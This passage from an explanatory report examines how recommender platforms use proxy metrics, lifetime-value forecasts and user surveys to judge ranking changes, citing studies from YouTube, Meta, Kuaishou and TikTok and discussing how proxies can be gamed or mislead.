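For example, if the music service sends more notifications, people may open the app more often, which would raise visits, plays and likes together. Because these increases share a cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. To find out whether people are glad they came back, the service needs a different kind of measurement, such as a survey.

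Requiring several proxies to improve also makes a team reject more good changes. If three independent tests each have 80% power, all three detect a real improvement only about half the time.

### Lifetime-value models

The lifetime-value models mentioned earlier forecast users' total worth to a company, which can fall even when the average per active user rises. For example, if light users leave, total listening falls but average listening among the remaining users rises. However, *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) notes that such estimates usually need long histories or detailed user models, so they are poorly suited to short tests.

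The forecast is still a combination of proxies, even when the company reports it in euros. Suppose the music service's model adds €0.10 for each extra like, €0.50 for each extra day of listening and €1 for each saved album:

| Change | Extra likes per user | Extra days | Extra saved albums | Forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More prominent like button | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | €0.06 |
| Better recommendations | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | €0.06 |

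A team that sees only the last column can't tell the two changes apart. Schultzberg therefore advises companies to show teams what the model contains, track each component separately, and be suspicious of a gain that comes from only one of them. This takes little work, but it also shows teams which behaviour to target, and it can't detect that the whole model is wrong. If notifications raise all three components, the forecast will look well supported, and only later data on what users were actually worth can correct it.

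### How a few survey answers can rank every item

The safeguards described so far mostly check a proxy against retention. Many platforms also survey people to learn whether they value what they see. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so engineers train a model on the answers they have to predict how any viewer would rate any video. They check the predictions against answers kept out of the training data.

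Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how a model can learn from few survey answers. Facebook asks randomly chosen people, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and collects thousands of answers a day. That would be far too few to train a ranking model from scratch, so engineers train a small additional model on top of the main one. Its inputs are the main model's predictions of how likely each person is to like, share or keep watching each video, and it only has to learn how these relate to the answers. The ranking formula then modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and lowers those with low predicted interest.

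Viewers said that only 48.3% of the videos Facebook's earlier rules identified as matching their interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its choices were still wrong. Because the model learns mostly from engagement predictions, it can correct how the ranking combines them but can't easily distinguish two videos that people treat the same way and value differently.

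In the earlier example of survey bias, dissatisfied viewers answered more often. But in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues studied a large recommender system at Google, where about 2% of people responded, and found that response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher.

The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. Suppose half of 10,000 viewers are satisfied, and 3% of them answer, compared with 1% of the others. The platform receives 150 satisfied answers and 50 dissatisfied ones, so 75% of viewers seem satisfied. Dividing each count by its response rate gives the correct totals of 5,000 each. In practice, the response rates have to be estimated by a model from data about the person, the video and the context, without the missing answer. If two viewers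 have identical data and only the satisfied one responds, the correction can't recover the other's opinion.

In an A/B test by Christakopoulou and colleagues, the correction significantly reduced unsatisfying experiences overall. The benefit was largest among users with low response rates, while those who responded most often had slightly more unsatisfying experiences than before.

### What platforms knew in 2024

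Cunningham and colleagues reviewed surveys and other signals that don't depend on engagement, drawing on a workshop with experts from seven platforms. Five of the seven used surveys about individual items. One platform said that its predictions of people's survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. A prediction like that is weak evidence about any one post, but it can still help to rank many posts. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the post with the highest predicted answer out of 100 will have an actual answer that is, on average, half a standard deviation above the mean.

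The wording of a question also matters. Participants found that people gave different answers when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. Companies can exploit this by trying different questions until they get answers that justify a decision they already want to make. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation.

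Negative feedback is also a useful signal, though people rarely give it. Facebook used clicks on the small "X" that hides a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding these predictions to the ranking led to a 3.3% rise in a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. *Unified Survey Modeling to Limit Negative User Experiences in Recommendation Systems* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok used surveys in the feed for a similar purpose, because ranking algorithms otherwise learn mainly from positive reactions.

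According to the review's abstract, adding quality scores and surveys can increase retention more than using engagement alone. The evidence for this is uneven. Support for quality scores comes from the long tests described earlier, in which YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos and Facebook removed its quality terms. For surveys, several platforms told the researchers that at least one of their prediction models correlated with long-term retention but others did not. The review also notes that its authors knew of no clear public evidence on this point.

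### Newer evidence on surveys and retention

Some public evidence has appeared since then. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that shows a satisfaction questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views. Viewers answer fewer than 2% of these questionnaires, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views. The model learns from the answers in a separate set of parameters so that the far more plentiful data on clicks and watch time don't outweigh them.

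In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked Meta users how likely they were to return to see more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding their answers to a model that predicted whether someone would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

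*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) combines surveys with behaviour on YouTube Shorts. Watching for 30 seconds means something different for a 30-second video than for a three-minute one, so the model first predicts each reaction from the video's length, the user's habits and the session. It then uses the part of the reaction that these factors don't explain to estimate a hidden value for the video.

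| System | Length of A/B test | Effect on answers or feedback | Effect on return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, interest survey | Not given | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Positive, but no figure given |
| Li and colleagues, Kuaishou | 7 days | Satisfied answers +0.5% to +0.9%, dissatisfied −0.7% to −1.1% | 7-day retention measure +0.04% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, return survey | 14 days | "Not interested" feedback −2.6% | Sessions per user +0.03% |
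| Chang and colleagues, YouTube Shorts | 14 days | Viewer enjoyment metric +2.67% | None given |

The improvements in survey answers are weak evidence on their own, because the systems optimised for those answers or for something close to them. Return visits are a better check, and the effects on them suggest that survey-trained ranking can bring people back slightly more often, at least for a week or two. The gain in sessions per user was three extra sessions in 10,000, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about six. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-term value to users.

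Their question also measures something different from satisfaction, and may favour different videos. Someone who scrolls compulsively and regrets it could truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. The answers may therefore help a platform predict its north star metric without narrowing the gap between that metric and user value.

Giving people what they ask for may also reduce viewing time. On Instagram, users can declare interests for the recommender to follow. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that recommendations matched to these interests were liked in 11.55% of views, compared with 9.90% for other recommendations, but people spent 10% less time on each. This was not an experiment, so the two sets of videos may have differed in other ways. Still, a team that judged the feature by viewing time alone might have rejected it.

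Even when viewers report their satisfaction accurately, their answers don't settle what a platform should recommend. YouTube notes that some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It therefore uses human evaluators to train a separate model to identify misinformation, and that model's output can override the predicted satisfaction ratings.

### Judging a change without inspiring it

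Schultzberg proposes that teams use any proxy to confirm that a change works, not to generate ideas for changes. A team that wants to help people discover music should expect likes to rise, and should worry if they don't, but it shouldn't start by asking how to get more likes. In a launch review, colleagues could ask whether the team would still want the change if nobody counted likes, a test that a pulsing like button would fail.

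A company that follows the rule gives up some easy gains, and it can't fully enforce the rule because it can't observe why a team chose an idea. The rule also doesn't catch well-meant mistakes. An editor who rewrites titles to help people find good shows may still mislead them, and clicks will rise whether the new titles help or mislead.

A more serious objection is that ranking algorithms can't follow the rule at all, because the proxy shapes every list they produce. AI agents that search for product changes can't follow it either if their task is to raise a metric. Breaking the rule also doesn't always do harm, judging by the launches that followed when Zito and colleagues added such signals to Google's models.

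For a ranking algorithm, then, the company has to apply the rule to the evaluation instead. It can let the algorithm optimise some signals, judge the result by others, and limit how far each new version departs from what the company has tested. This separation is hard to maintain because when a signal predicts retention or satisfaction well, engineers will want to add it to the model. A company could keep the answers to one survey question out of training permanently. Its recommendations might be slightly worse, but it would have a measure of satisfaction that the algorithm had never been trained to raise.
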